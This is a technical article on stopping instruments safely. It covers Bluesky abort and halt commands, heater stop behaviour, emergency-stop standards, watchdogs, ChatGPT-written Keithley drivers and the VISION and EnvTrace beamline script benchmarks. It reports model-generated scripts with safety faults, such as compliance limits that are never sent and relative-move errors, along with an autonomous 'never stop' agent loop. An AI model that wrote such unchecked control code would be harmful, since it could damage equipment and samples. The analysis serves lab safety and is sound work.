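| `RE.abort()` | Runs | Stopped | Bluesky marks the run "abort" |
| `RE.halt()` | Skipped | Stopped | The run ends at once |

Stop and abort differ only in how they label the data. Abort is the better choice after a fault because its label prevents anyone from later mistaking a truncated run for a complete one.

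Bluesky's menu describes halt as "Emergency Stop", although halt removes no power and depends on the same Python process as the other commands. It is useful when the clean-up itself would be dangerous. Many plans finish by driving the motors back to where they started, which could drag a bent part across a detector after a collision. Halt skips that return move, but according to the NSLS-II source code, the engine still sends a stop command to every device it has moved when it exits.

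None of these commands works if the engine is stuck. ISIS Computing Group's *Troubleshooting*, written for users of the ISIS neutron source in Britain, warns against calling Python's ordinary `time.sleep()` in a plan, because it blocks the loop that handles incoming requests and a double Ctrl+C may then do nothing. The settling function in the repaired heating script calls `time.sleep(1)` repeatedly for almost two hours. This is fine in a plain script, but anyone who pasted the function into a Bluesky plan could lose the ability to interrupt the run. The plan should use Bluesky's own sleep command, or the device should wait until it has settled before reporting that it has finished.

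Other code in a program can also undo an abort. On an imaging instrument at the Paul Scherrer Institute, a routine retried any rotation that had not finished, because a safety check sometimes tripped without cause. PSI's *fix(LamNI): don't auto-retry lsamrot moves aborted by stop()* explains that the routine couldn't distinguish these trips from a user pressing Ctrl+C. When a user did that, the routine cleared the errors and sent the motor to the original target again. The fix, which the developers list as co-authored by Claude Sonnet 5, makes the routine record each stop request and check for one before retrying. A program that lets a model react to failures needs the same check.

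### What a stop command does to a heater

A stop command halts a motor, but its effect on a heater depends on how the driver implements it. In ophyd, a temperature controller's stop signal is optional. If a device has no stop method, the RunEngine writes a line to its debugging log and continues, so a heater set to 250 °C keeps heating to that temperature.

The apstools package has a class that adds a stop method to such devices, and uses it for Linkam heating stages. If the stage has not reached its set-point, the method makes the current temperature the new set-point. An abort at 180 °C on the way up therefore holds the sample at 180 °C, and an abort at 250 °C leaves it at 250 °C, because neither turns the heater off. The class description reverses the condition, as though the method acted only on a stage that had reached its set-point, which could mislead a model that reads the description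 but not the code.

When a controller ramps its own set-point, the software can count the stage as finished mid-ramp. The stop method then sends no new value, so the ramp continues after the abort.

Bluesky can also use a monitor called a suspender to pause a run when a reading goes out of range and resume it when the reading recovers. Suppose a suspender watches for temperatures above 260 °C, and a stage on its way to 250 °C overshoots to 262 °C. The RunEngine suspends the run and calls the stop method, which makes 262 °C the new set-point. The stage then stays at 262 °C, so the run never resumes. Users can prevent this by giving the suspender a short plan that switches off the heater when the suspender trips.

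Another fix changes the stop method itself. PSI's *changed/fixed behaviour of stop commands in PPMS* describes such a change in the software for an instrument that controls a sample's temperature and magnetic field. A stop there also creates a new target, but the code now keeps it between the previous target and the target of the interrupted ramp. With this limit, the stage would return to 250 °C after the same overshoot.

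### Emergency stops and stop categories

IEC's standard 60204-1 (2021), on the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories:

- Category 0 removes power from the motors at once, and the machine coasts or brakes mechanically.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the drives bring the machine to rest, then removes it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

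An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, according to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL that cites the standard. The choice depends on a risk assessment of the machine. A Bluesky pause or an ordinary stop command leaves the motors powered, so it corresponds to category 2 at best.

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), specifies how an emergency stop must behave. Its definition covers damage to the machine and to work in progress as well as danger to people, so it also applies to protecting an expensive detector. A single human action starts the stop. The function must be available at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, in every operating mode. It must stop hazardous movement without creating new hazards, and nobody should have to consider the consequences before pressing the button.

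The stop then stays in effect until a person resets it. Start commands must not work before the reset, and the reset itself must not start the machine.

That last rule is not enough when a script controls the motor. Cutting the motor's power doesn't end the Python program that was driving it. If the program is still retrying its last move when someone resets the button, its next command counts as a new start command, and the motor may move. Operators should end the script before they reset the stop. They should also remeasure the stage's position, because a stage that coasted may no longer be where the software last recorded it.

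ISO also forbids using an emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards, because it works only if somebody is there to press it. A stage that runs unattended overnight, for example, still needs limit switches.

### Stopping distance and the language model

The distance a stage travels after a fault has two parts, one from the delay before braking starts and one from the braking:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

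A stage moving at 10 mm/s and braking at 50 mm/s² needs 1 mm to stop. If the electronics take 0.2 seconds to react, the stage travels another 2 mm before braking, for a total of 3 mm.

If the control program sends the sensor readings to a language model and waits five seconds for it to decide whether to stop, the stage covers 50 mm before the 3 mm stop begins. If the detector is 10 mm away, the delays must total less than 0.9 seconds for the stage to stop in time. Stronger brakes would hardly help, since braking accounts for only 1 mm of the 53. Limiting the speed to 1 mm/s would shorten the whole stop to about 5.2 mm, even with the model's five seconds included.

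Faster models will shorten the wait, but they still can't serve as the emergency stop. A model needs a running program and usually a network connection to a company's servers, and ISO requires the stop to work at all times. The model also has to interpret the readings correctly. In the laser tests, Claude gave a plausible physical explanation for a bad curve, and a model that made the same mistake with a motor's readings would let the motor keep moving. The standard specifies a button because an emergency stop has to work without any interpretation.

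A model can still help by noticing slow faults, such as a temperature that drifts over an hour, and requesting an abort. Because these faults develop slowly, designers may want a person to approve the request, as Lightfall, a system for synchrotron beamlines, requires before an abort-and-reset. An emergency stop should not require confirmation.

Someone who takes a second to reach the stop button adds another 10 mm of travel at the same speed, so at short range only a limit switch or a soft limit will prevent the collision.

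### Safe states

Removing power makes many machines safe, but a vertical stage is the standard exception. DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that the brake inside the motor is usually all that holds such an axis at rest. Wear or oil can weaken the brake until the axis sinks or falls. DGUV prefers a category 1 stop where the risk assessment allows it, because the motor then slows the axis and the brake lasts longer. It also warns that a brake can pass a test at standstill and still take longer than expected to stop a moving load.

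The problem is milder in horizontal machines. According to Agilent's *Emergency stops*, the arm of one of the company's plate-handling robots may keep moving after an emergency stop until it reaches the end of its travel. Agilent tells users not to press the button to pause a run, since they may be unable to resume it.

Heaters fit the stop categories badly because a hot object has no equivalent of standstill. When the power goes off, a heated stage starts to cool at a rate equal to its temperature above the room's divided by its time constant. A small stage at 250 °C in a 25 °C room, with a time constant of two minutes, starts cooling at 225 / 2, or about 112 °C per minute. The two-line script was dangerous to a glass plate at 100 °C per minute, and cooling is harder on glass than heating. A heavy furnace at the same temperature, with a time constant of two hours, would start cooling at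 less than 2 °C per minute, so cutting its power would not harm the same plate.

For the small stage, the safer response to most faults is a slow ramp down with the power on. But if the temperature sensor has come loose, the controller has no true reading to guide the ramp, and the heater should go off even if that ruins the sample. The restoring function in the Advanced Photon Source guide always sets the heater power to "off" before restoring anything else. Turning the heater off first is sensible for an empty furnace but could crack the glass plate. The guide says that safe settings differ between instruments and that the order can matter.

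Cutting power to the cooling of cold equipment, such as the pnCCD cameras at LCLS, could warm it too quickly. A general "make everything safe" command written by a model is therefore a guess, unless someone who knows the apparatus has written down each device's safe state.

### Watchdog timers

Clean-up code and stop commands don't work after the computer crashes, and during an overnight run there may be nobody to press the emergency stop button. A watchdog timer covers this case. The script sends a signal, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and each heartbeat restarts a countdown. If the countdown reaches zero, the watchdog puts the device into its safe state. The watchdog has to run outside the script, preferably in the device's controller or a separate circuit, because a computer crash would also stop a watchdog running on that computer.

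The countdown must be longer than any normal silence. In the heating script, the longest silence is the ten-second measurement, so 30 seconds would be enough. In 30 seconds the stage can warm by 1 °C at a ramp rate of 2 °C per minute, or by 50 °C at 100 °C per minute, so a fast ramp needs a shorter countdown or a controller that already has its own upper temperature limit.

The script's main loop should send the heartbeat. A programmer or a model might move it to a background thread to stop false alarms, but it would then continue after the main loop had frozen.

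Some hardware has a simpler protection against a lost signal. Wavelength Electronics makes temperature controllers that take their set-point as a voltage from another device. With a common type of sensor, zero volts corresponds to a high temperature, so a disconnected cable would otherwise make the controller heat a laser diode at full current. A circuit in the controller prevents this by replacing any set-point below about 0.3 V with a default of about 1 V. The circuit responds only to a missing voltage, so if the script crashes and the voltage source holds its last value, the controller keeps following that value.

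A watchdog detects only missing heartbeats, so it won't trip if a script heats the stage to 520 °C instead of 250 °C but still sends its heartbeat every second. Protecting against that fault requires an over-temperature switch with its own sensor, wired to cut power to the heater whatever the script does.

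## Drivers written by ChatGPT for bench instruments

People wrote the instrument packages described so far, and others have used them for years. A laboratory without a driver for an instrument can now ask a language model to write one. Any protection then depends on the model including it, unless the user asks for it or the instrument already has it.

At the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, Fébba, Egbo and colleagues used ChatGPT-4 to write Python control software for a Keithley 2400, a source-measure unit found in many materials laboratories (*From text to test*, 2024).

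### What current compliance does

When a source-measure unit applies a voltage, the device under test determines how much current flows. In a diode, an extra tenth of a volt can increase the current about tenfold, and a failing device may become almost a short circuit. Current compliance is a limit on that current. If the device would draw more, the instrument lowers the voltage until the current is back at the limit.

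Suppose the Keithley is applying 10 V when the device fails and its resistance drops to 10 ohms. Without a low current limit, the device would draw 1 A, which the Keithley can supply at that voltage, and produce 10 W of heat. With a limit of 10 mA, the voltage falls to 0.1 V and the heat to 1 mW.

The compliance limit stays in force if the script crashes, but reaching it doesn't end the measurement. Keithley's *2400 Series SourceMeter® User’s Manual* (2011) lists "Abort on compliance" as off by default, so a sweep continues through its remaining voltages with the broken device still connected.

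### The 10 mA default

The researcher's prompt asked for a compliance of 10 mA by default, which the user could change. It also told ChatGPT not to run anything, because the researcher would try each script on the instrument and report back. The code that came back dealt with compliance in three places, shown here without the lines between them:

```python
self.current_compliance = 0.01     # on creating the object
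self.instrument.write("*RST")      # on connecting
self.instrument.write(f":SENS:CURR:PROT {compliance}")  # on request
```

The first line only stores the number in Python. The second resets the instrument to its factory settings. The third sends a current limit to the instrument, but it runs only if the script calls a separate method, `set_current_compliance`. ChatGPT's first usage example called that method, so the 10 mA limit was in force when the team tested the class. Its example for the first voltage-sweep function left out the call. That script would have connected, reset the instrument and run the sweep with the factory limit, because the 10 mA value was stored only in Python.

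The factory current limit is probably much lower than 10 mA. *Set compliance limit*, a page from the manual of a related Keithley model, gives 105 microamperes. If the 2400 resets to the same value, a driver written without the 10 mA request could have had a limit about 95 times lower. The diode's curve would have gone flat at 105 microamperes, and the user would have asked for a higher limit. The risk starts at that point, because someone has to choose the new limit and the driver accepts any value. ChatGPT might also have chosen 10 mA unprompted, since the Keithley manual uses that value in its basic programming example.

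The method passes any value it receives to the instrument, with no upper limit, and the instrument can deliver up to 1.05 amperes at 21 V, 105 times the default. ChatGPT did make the class raise an error if the user selects a panel other than front or rear, or a measurement mode other than two-wire or four-wire, but the methods that set current and voltage ranges have no such checks. Fébba and colleagues had expected this omission because they hadn't told the model which values the instrument allows.

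Connecting through ChatGPT's class would reset the 2400 and switch off a hardware interlock without a warning, a side effect that neither the prompt nor the code mentions. The interlock uses an "output enable" line at the back of the unit, which a laboratory can wire to a switch on the lid of a test fixture so that the unit can't apply a voltage while the lid is open. A software setting turns the interlock on, and the *2400 Series SourceMeter® User's Manual* gives its factory setting as disabled. The same reset sets overvoltage protection to "none". Keithley's programming examples begin with this reset, so a careful person following the manual could make the same mistake.

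A few lines would fix both the unsent default and the missing cap:

```python
MAX_COMPLIANCE = 0.02     # amperes, from whoever mounted the device

def connect(self):
    self.open_and_reset()
    self.set_current_compliance(self.current_compliance)

def set_current_compliance(self, amps):
    if not 0 < amps <= MAX_COMPLIANCE:
        raise ValueError("compliance outside the permitted range")
    self.instrument.write(f":SENS:CURR:PROT {amps}")
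    self.current_compliance = amps
```

A laboratory that uses the lid switch would also re-enable it in `connect`. The cap, like the extra range in QCoDeS, stops helping if a model removes it, which is one reason to give models reviewed drivers that they can't edit.

### How the team checked the driver

The researcher ran each new piece of code on the Keithley and described any failure to ChatGPT, which revised the code. The voltage sweep took the most attempts, and it worked only after the researcher pasted in an example from the instrument's manual.

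| Fault in the generated code | Correction |
|---|---|
| The sweep never switched the output on | ChatGPT, after several attempts and the manual's example |
| Python stopped waiting before the sweep had finished | ChatGPT added a timeout of 25 seconds |
| The sweep mishandled the choice between fixed and automatic ranges | The researcher, by hand |
| The count of sweep points was wrong for some directions | The researcher, by hand |
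| Buttons in the graphical interface worked with no instrument connected | ChatGPT, when asked |

Most of these faults were harmless to the device. A sweep that never switches its output on can't damage anything.

The timeout is more of a concern, because when it expires, Python stops waiting but the instrument keeps sweeping. A sweep of 2,500 points, with each reading lasting one cycle of 60 Hz mains, takes at least 42 seconds and would exceed the new limit too. The sweep method had no error handling, so the script would stop with the voltage still applied.

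ChatGPT's early version used the absolute value of the voltage difference to calculate the number of points in a sweep, but a later rewrite dropped the absolute value. A sweep from 10 V down to −5 V in steps of 0.1 V then has a point count of −149, which somebody will notice. But if a rewrite dropped the line that sends the compliance to the instrument, and the factory default limit was high, the sweep would look normal until a device failed. Fébba and colleagues report that repeated revisions lost essential functions, and they recommend a detailed review.

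Running the code on the instrument reveals a missing current limit only if the test would push the current past the intended limit. A 1,000-ohm resistor in place of the device is enough for this. In a sweep from 0 to 12 V, the current should stop rising at 10 V if the 10 mA limit is working. If it stops rising at about 0.1 V, the instrument is still using a reset value of 105 microamperes. If it climbs to 12 mA, the limit is too high or absent, and the resistor dissipates only 0.14 watts.

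The team then used the driver to test a new type of gallium oxide diode for high-temperature, high-power electronics. They swept it from −5 to 10 V at temperatures between 300 and 550 °C and reported no problems with the software. For these runs they raised the compliance to 200 mA, twenty times the default, which increased the most heat the instrument could put into the diode at 10 V from 0.1 to 2 watts. That was reasonable for a power device, but it also shows that a default limit restricts little if users can change it.

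In some runs the team also passed hydrogen over the diode at 500 °C and recorded a curve every minute, without first letting it settle. The leakage current kept rising. They attribute this to the diode not reaching equilibrium, probably because the chamber was large. Skipping the settling period did not harm the study, because the team knew about it and reported it.

In the graphical interface, the researcher let the user enter a current compliance but fixed the overvoltage setting at 20 V and left it off the screen. Someone working only through the interface can therefore raise the current limit but not the voltage limit.

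### A motorised stage, confirmed step by step

*Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models* (Xie, He and Castellanos-Gomez, 2025) describes a set-up in which a motorised stage moves a sample under an optical fibre in two directions, stopping at each point while a Keithley 2450 measures the current from a light detector. Each reading becomes one pixel of an image. With the set-up slightly rearranged, the same code scans a spot of light across a detector to map how strongly each part responds.

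The team divided the programming into four prompts: connect to the stage, measure a current, combine the two, and save the data. Each prompt told ChatGPT to begin with very simple code and "stop at every step for me to confirm it works". The user ran each piece of code on the equipment and reported the result before ChatGPT wrote the next one. The team calls this the STEP approach, for segment, test, evaluate, proceed.

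In the prompts, Xie and colleagues also suggest low voltages for the first electrical tests (0.01 V for the first measurement and 0.1 V for the scan), so a mistake in the early code would be unlikely to damage the detector. Every prompt except the last, which covers saving the data, includes an instruction to make a "fresh start" with all connections cleared. This closes connections left open by the previous script, but it doesn't return the stage to a known position or change its stored speed.

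The team didn't ask for a limit on travel or speed in any of the four prompts, and the article describes no such limit in the finished scripts. If one applied, either ChatGPT added it unasked or it was already in the stage's controller. Because the stage used a less common protocol, the team put the manufacturer's documentation into the prompts and used the system's responses to refine the code, but the article doesn't list the errors that came up.

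Confirming each step works well for faults that show up on the first move, such as a wrong port or a reversed axis, but less well for faults that take time to appear. One of the images used a grid of 416 by 160 points. Suppose each move is 0.05 mm and the stage can travel 10 mm before it reaches an obstacle. A row needs 415 moves, or 20.75 mm. The first 200 moves succeed, so a user who watches ten of them confirms the code, and the stage hits the obstacle on move 201. Driving the stage slowly to the four corners of the scan before starting would expose the problem in about a minute, and soft limits would stop the stage even if nobody was watching.

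The other weakness is that the user finds out whether a fragment is safe by running it. University of Cambridge's *AI-Powered Code Compresses Microscope Software Development from Months to Weeks* (2026) describes a more cautious approach. A team used ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to write the control system for a scanning helium microscope. Each model checked the other's code, the team tested the code on simulated instruments, and a person approved it before it ran on the microscope. The work still took only three weeks, and the images were as good as those from the hand-written system.

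### From "stop at every step" to "never stop"

In the same article, Xie and colleagues also built an agent that works without a person in the loop. It requests Python code from ChatGPT-4.1, runs it on the Keithley 2450, and sends the output or error message back to the model for the next attempt. Its standing instruction ends, "If error, fix it. Never stop, always move forward." The agent measured a photoresistor, a component whose resistance depends on light, from −5 to 5 V.

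The instruction requires the model to reset the instrument, handle errors and always clean up, but it doesn't include a current limit. The loop corrects only problems that raise an error, and excessive current through a photoresistor doesn't raise one. Even a script that sets a limit should read it back. According to *General operation*, a section of the 2450's manual, the limit must be more than 0.1% of a fixed measurement range, and the instrument automatically changes a value that is too low. On a 1-ampere range, a requested limit of 0.1 mA would end up at 1 mA or more.

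Fébba and colleagues considered letting GPT-4 control their Keithley directly but decided against it. In their preprint, they called direct control "highly risky" and wrote that it would need human-written code to restrict the inputs and set safety bounds. Xie and colleagues also recommend testing generated code in a sandbox under human supervision, and suggest rule-based safety layers for future systems. A photoresistor costs very little, so it was a sensible device for trying the agent without those layers, but the same loop would be a poor choice for a one-off device.

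### Who knows to ask for a limit

Both teams want to make automation available to researchers who can't program, and they have a good case. Graduate students usually write this kind of software after a long time with the manuals, while Fébba and colleagues had a working driver in a few hours. Commercial software often can't handle a custom set-up, so a group without a programmer may have to take its measurements by hand. Such a group's realistic alternative to ChatGPT's driver is a student's first attempt, which could just as easily leave out the compliance limit.

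Writing the 10 mA line took some knowledge of electronics, but not of Python. A physicist who has never programmed may know how much current a diode can take and can now ask for that limit in plain English, but probably wouldn't notice that the code stores the number without sending it to the instrument. A programmer might spot that at once but not know that the device needs a limit. Fébba and colleagues found that review by someone with programming experience was important and caught flaws that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Someone with neither kind of knowledge would depend on the factory settings and whatever the model added.

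ChatGPT could have got some of the missing information by asking. The researcher's prompt invited it to request clarification, but it did not ask what the Keithley would be connected to. Today's models are much less likely to lose a line of code between revisions, but they still can't work out what an unnamed device can tolerate.

Fébba and colleagues also made a template in which users describe their instrument and the functions they want, and tried it on the Keithley and a machine that deposits thin films. They warn that ChatGPT implements only the methods specified in the completed template, so a user who doesn't think of a current limit may not get one. A required field for the highest current the device can take would prompt every user for a limit, including those who had never heard of a compliance limit.

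The question matters more now that Febba and Zakutayev (2024) have released the driver as open-source software, because other laboratories' samples may depend on a current limit chosen for one laboratory's work. A limit of 10 mA is slightly too low for the laser diode in the earlier tests to lase, but it could destroy a sensor built for microamperes. In a shared driver, compliance would be better as a mandatory parameter.

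## VISION and EnvTrace: beamline scripts tested in simulation

At Brookhaven's Complex Materials Scattering beamline, a model's script can run on a simulated copy of the instrument before it runs on the real one, whereas the drivers that ChatGPT wrote had their first test on real equipment. The model also has less to write, because beamline staff had already written the functions that move and heat the sample. It only has to call them in the right order with the right numbers.

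VISION, the beamline's assistant, turns spoken or typed requests into Python. Mathur, Yager and colleagues (2024) describe the first version in *VISION*, along with a demonstration in which a user moved, heated and measured a thin polymer film by voice. The same group later built a simulator, added it to VISION, and used it in EnvTrace, their method for scoring generated scripts. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A VISION for an AI Lab Partner* describes the assistant as an active demonstration at this one beamline, with further tests and more beamlines to follow.

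### From a spoken request to the beamline

VISION divides the work among several models. One turns speech into text, and another classifies the request as hardware control, data analysis or note-taking. For hardware control, a model called the Operator writes the Python code. The code appears on the screen, where the user can edit or confirm it. VISION then types it into the beamline's Bluesky terminal with simulated keystrokes.

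Sending generated code as keystrokes made the system easy to install, because scientists could keep typing their own commands in the same terminal. It also lets that code do anything the person at the keyboard can do. Mathur and colleagues call the method "not robust" and suggest Bluesky's Queue Server, a separate program that manages and runs experiment plans. The project's code page, CFN-softbio's *VISION*, still lists keystrokes as the default.

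The Operator's prompt lists the functions the model may use, with the type and unit of each argument, and includes notes and sample requests with matching code. Mathur and colleagues tell the model not to invent functions, but the prompt can't enforce this, so an invented call fails only when Python reaches it. In the EnvTrace tests, Qwen2.5-Coder, the model that first served as the Operator, had to move a sample by 5.8 mm and align it. It wrote the move correctly but then called `sam.aligned()`, which doesn't exist, so the script stopped after the sample had moved. A user who corrected the name and ran both lines again would move the sample another 5.8 mm.

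The prompt gives no permitted range for any position or temperature. The sample entry in CFN-softbio's format for describing functions has fields for an argument's name, type and unit, but none for a minimum or maximum. A laboratory would have to write a limit as a note and rely on the model to follow it. The motors' soft limits therefore matter as much as they do for a hand-written script. The user's check before confirming matters too, although people don't always read what they approve.

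Experienced users can add a function by describing it aloud. Another model turns the description into a new entry, which becomes part of later prompts once the user confirms it. If a user gives the wrong unit, the Operator could repeat the mistake in every script that uses the function.

The recommended response to a stop request in the prompt is to press Ctrl+C, then run `RE.abort()` and `beam.off()`. The keypress is necessary because the terminal can't run a typed command while the previous one is running. Switching off the beam protects the sample and detector from further X-rays, but it doesn't change the heater's set-point.

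### Ramp rates and waiting in the Operator prompt

Mathur and colleagues anticipated both faults in the two-line heating script. In their notes on the Linkam heating stage, they warn the model that the set-temperature command is non-blocking and that the stage keeps its previous ramp rate unless the script sets a new one. They also tell the model that if the user doesn't give a rate, "you can put the ramp rate to 30 (maximum)", in °C per minute.

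The user can see the rate of 30 °C/min in the code before confirming it, but the fastest rate the prompt allows is a poor default. The stage heats from 25 to 250 °C in 7.5 minutes at that rate, compared with 112.5 minutes at 2 °C/min. The centre of the 1 cm glass plate is then about 12.5 °C cooler than its faces, compared with 0.8 °C at the slower rate. A thin film would be more likely to peel than to crack.

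The model could ask the user for a rate, but the prompt tells it to output only code. Mathur and colleagues were working on a version that would ask for missing information.

For the wait, they tell the model to keep reading the temperature in a loop until it comes within a small margin of the target. The prompt includes two worked examples of this. One raises the temperature by 2 °C after each measurement:

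```python
temperature = sam.linkamTemperature()        # first reading
sam.setLinkamTemperature(
    sam.linkamTemperature() + 2)             # second reading, plus 2
while sam.linkamTemperature() < temperature + 2:
    pass                                     # no tolerance, no timeout
```

The code reads the temperature twice. If noise makes the second reading 0.05 °C lower than the first, the set-point is 0.05 °C below the temperature the loop waits for. Usually a little overshoot or noise will end the loop, but if the stage settles just below its set-point, the script will keep waiting with the heater on.

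The other example heats the stage to 100 °C at 2 °C per minute and measures every 2 °C on the way. Its loop has a tolerance of 0.1 °C but no timeout. It needs no dwell time because the user wants measurements during the ramp, and the temperature rises only 0.17 °C during each five-second exposure.

| Situation | 2 °C step example | 100 °C ramp example |
|---|---|---|
| Stage settles 0.05 °C below its set-point | Waits forever | Works |
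| Heater fails on the way up | Waits forever | Waits forever |
| Sensor returns "not a number" | Measures at once | Measures at once |
| Model reuses the loop for cooling | Measures at once | Measures at once |

Cooling is the most likely of these to cause trouble because the problem can occur without an equipment fault. If a user asks for a measurement at 50 °C after a run at 250 °C, a loop that waits while the temperature is below 49.9 °C ends immediately, and the script measures at 250 °C. The loop would avoid this if it compared the absolute difference between the current and target temperatures with the tolerance, as the repaired heating script does.

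The step example also bases each new set-point on the measured temperature, so errors add up. If the stage reads 0.3 °C high each time, the twentieth set-point is 5.7 °C too high. The code also can't meet the sample request for a measurement every five seconds, because the exposure takes two seconds and the 2 °C rise takes four at the maximum rate.

A motor example has a similar error. The request is to raise the sample in steps of 0.5 mm until it reaches 5 mm. The loop runs 11 times, so a sample that starts at zero ends at 5.5 mm. Half a millimetre rarely matters on this stage, but models imitate the examples in their prompts, so a laboratory should test those examples as carefully as it tests a driver.

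### How EnvTrace scores a script

Mathur and colleagues first scored the Operator by comparing its code with reference code, character by character. Qwen2.5-Coder's code matched exactly for 77.5% of 120 short requests. The method counted harmless differences as failures. For example, in a scan of the X-ray beam's angle to the sample from 0.05 to 1.5 degrees, the model named a variable `theta` where one reference had `angle`. Both scripts also took a last measurement at 1.51 degrees, just past the requested end, and no comparison between them could reveal this shared mistake.

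EnvTrace compares what the scripts do. The simulator provides software versions of the sample motors, the Linkam stage and the detector, with the same process variables as the real devices. When a script moves a simulated motor, the simulator stores the new position, and the next command starts from there. A catch-all program accepts commands to less important devices and ignores them. The beamline's own Python functions run on top without any changes. A test then has four steps:

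1. EnvTrace runs the reference script and records each change in the monitored process variables, with its name, new value and time.
2. It runs the generated script and records the same things.
3. It aligns the two records, pairing changes that correspond and marking those that are missing or extra.
4. It calculates a score between 0 and 1 from the aligned records.

For a task that involves heating, the score is:

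full score = 0.6 × state match + 0.2 × timing + 0.2 × temperature

The state match is the number of pairs with the same name and value, divided by the length of the aligned record. Extra and missing changes make the record longer and so lower the score. This part leaves out temperature changes. The timing part compares the pace and total duration of the matched changes. The temperature part compares the two heating curves:

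temperature = 0.7 × e^(−mean error / 15) + 0.3 × e^(−final error / 15)

Both errors are in °C. For a task without heating, the weights are 0.8 for the state match and 0.2 for timing. The script with `sam.aligned()` had a state match of 50% and perfect timing, so it scored 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

Van der Vleuten and colleagues also report a pass-or-fail strict accuracy. Temperature changes aside, a script must make exactly the same changes as the reference in the same order to pass. Its total duration must be within 25% of the reference, and it must pass three further checks on pace. For heating tasks, the mean and final temperature errors must each be no more than 5 °C.

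The method also works when one line of code starts many actions. When asked for a grid of measurements, GPT-4o used a different Bluesky function from the reference, but both versions produced the same 94 changes. Comparing the text of the two lines could not have shown this.

### Results for 31 models and two scientists

The benchmark has 116 simple tasks, most of them one or two commands long, and 20 complex ones with loops or conditions. Van der Vleuten and colleagues tested 31 models (counting variants of the same model separately), running each three times on every task. Two beamline scientists also wrote code for the complex tasks and debugged it in the simulator before EnvTrace scored it.

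| Code writer | Simple tasks, strict accuracy | Complex tasks, strict accuracy | Complex tasks, full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast | 96% | 60% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 58% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4 (with reasoning) | 95% | 57% | 89% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 96% | 52% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (with reasoning) | 96% | 48% | 91% |
| Qwen3-Coder (480 billion parameters) | 96% | 32% | 82% |
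| Athene-v2 | 53% | 5% | 58% |
| Beamline scientist 1 | not tested | 55% | 94% |
| Beamline scientist 2 | not tested | 40% | 85% |

The best models matched the scientists on the complex tasks, and most of them finished in seconds, while the scientists took minutes. The exact order means little because each of the 20 tasks is worth five percentage points, so Grok-4 Fast's lead over the first scientist is one task.

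Small differences on the simple tasks mean even less. When van der Vleuten and colleagues scored the reference code against itself, it passed the strict test only 89.4% of the time, because the simulated devices respond at slightly different speeds in each run. Several models scored higher, probably because EnvTrace reuses the stored record for code it has already run.

Most of the smaller open models did badly with the full prompt of about 5,000 words. Qwen2.5-Coder's full score on the simple tasks was 38% with that prompt, but 98.5% with a prompt of about 2,000 words that covered fewer functions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99.5% with both. A laboratory that runs a small model on its own computers can't assume that more warnings in the prompt will make the scripts safer. It should retest the whole prompt after each addition.

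All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and there seem to be no published runs with the much stronger models of 2026. The newer models would probably do better on the tasks these models got wrong, but better code would not resolve the many mismatches caused by ambiguous requests.

A request can have more than one acceptable script. After a series of measurements, for example, one scientist returned the sample to its starting position and another left it where it was. Someone who asks for a measurement every ten seconds may or may not mean to include the exposure time in the ten seconds. Some models switched on a heating stage that the reference script assumed was already on, which was harmless but added a change to the record. EnvTrace scores each script against the closest of several reference answers, but no task had more than four.

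The scoring also gives no credit for caution. With high reasoning, GPT-5 added error handling to a simple move, which doesn't change the record when nothing goes wrong. Similarly, a settling loop produces the same record with or without a timeout, as long as the heater works. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 sometimes lost marks because it asked about the exposure time instead of writing code. That question was unnecessary because the user only wanted to move the sample, but a model that correctly asked for a missing ramp rate would also lose marks.

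### The mistaken map scan

One of the complex tasks asks for a map of a small area, with x from 0 to 0.3 mm in steps of 0.15 mm and y from 0 to 0.6 mm in steps of 0.2 mm. That makes 12 points. Athene-v2, an open model, wrote the loops correctly but used the commands for relative moves. With the positions written out, its script was equivalent to this:

```python
for x in (0, 0.15, 0.3):
    for y in (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6):
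        sam.xr(x)        # moves by x; xabs would move to x
        sam.yr(y)        # moves by y; yabs would move to y
        sam.measure(1)
```

In the first column, the sample moves by 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 mm in y, a total of 1.2 mm. The second and third columns each add another 1.2 mm, so the scan ends at y = 3.6 mm instead of 0.6 mm. In x it ends at 1.8 mm instead of 0.3 mm. Only the first three of the 12 measurements fall inside the requested area. Python raises no error, and the script produces the expected 12 data files.

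A drift of 3.6 mm would probably spoil only the data, but the same mistake grows quickly in a finer scan. If both axes have N points and the range in y is R, the final position is:

final y = N² × R / 2

For a 2 mm by 2 mm map with 21 points on each side, this gives 441 mm. The stage would reach a soft limit or a limit switch long before that. If neither stopped it, it would hit whatever was in the way.

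The faulty script scored 0.531 on EnvTrace. Van der Vleuten and colleagues say that scores below 0.6 almost always mean a significant failure, so their rule correctly flagged this script. GPT-5 with high reasoning scored only a little higher, 0.654, for a scan that covered the right points in a zigzag, which shortens the motor's travel. Van der Vleuten and colleagues classify that result as a mismatch, not an error.

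The zigzag script also uses relative moves, though, and never sends the sample to the starting point. The scan covered the right area in the simulator because the sample was already at zero. If the sample had been at x = 2 mm, the script would have mapped from 2 to 2.3 mm. A simulator test that always starts from zero can't reveal this fault.

### A high score for a dangerous ramp

Van der Vleuten and colleagues designed the full score to compare how well models write code, and they gave temperature a low weight so that different valid ways of heating a sample would all score well. The figures that follow are calculations of how a harmful script would score under their formula, not results from their tests.

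Suppose a script makes all the right measurements at the right times and ends at the right temperature, but its heating curve is wrong by an average of 60 °C. The temperature part is then 0.7 × e^(−4) + 0.3, or about 0.31, and the full score is:

0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.31 ≈ 0.86

That score falls between 0.7 and 0.9, a range that van der Vleuten and colleagues describe as often "largely correct", with minor flaws. Bigger errors hardly change the score. For example, a user might ask for a ramp from 25 to 250 °C at 2 °C per minute in a two-hour experiment with a measurement every ten minutes. If the script ramps at 30 °C per minute instead, the mean error is about 98 °C, but the score is still 0.86. If the script heated the sample to 520 °C instead of 250 °C, the temperature part of the score would be almost zero, but the full score would still be 0.80.

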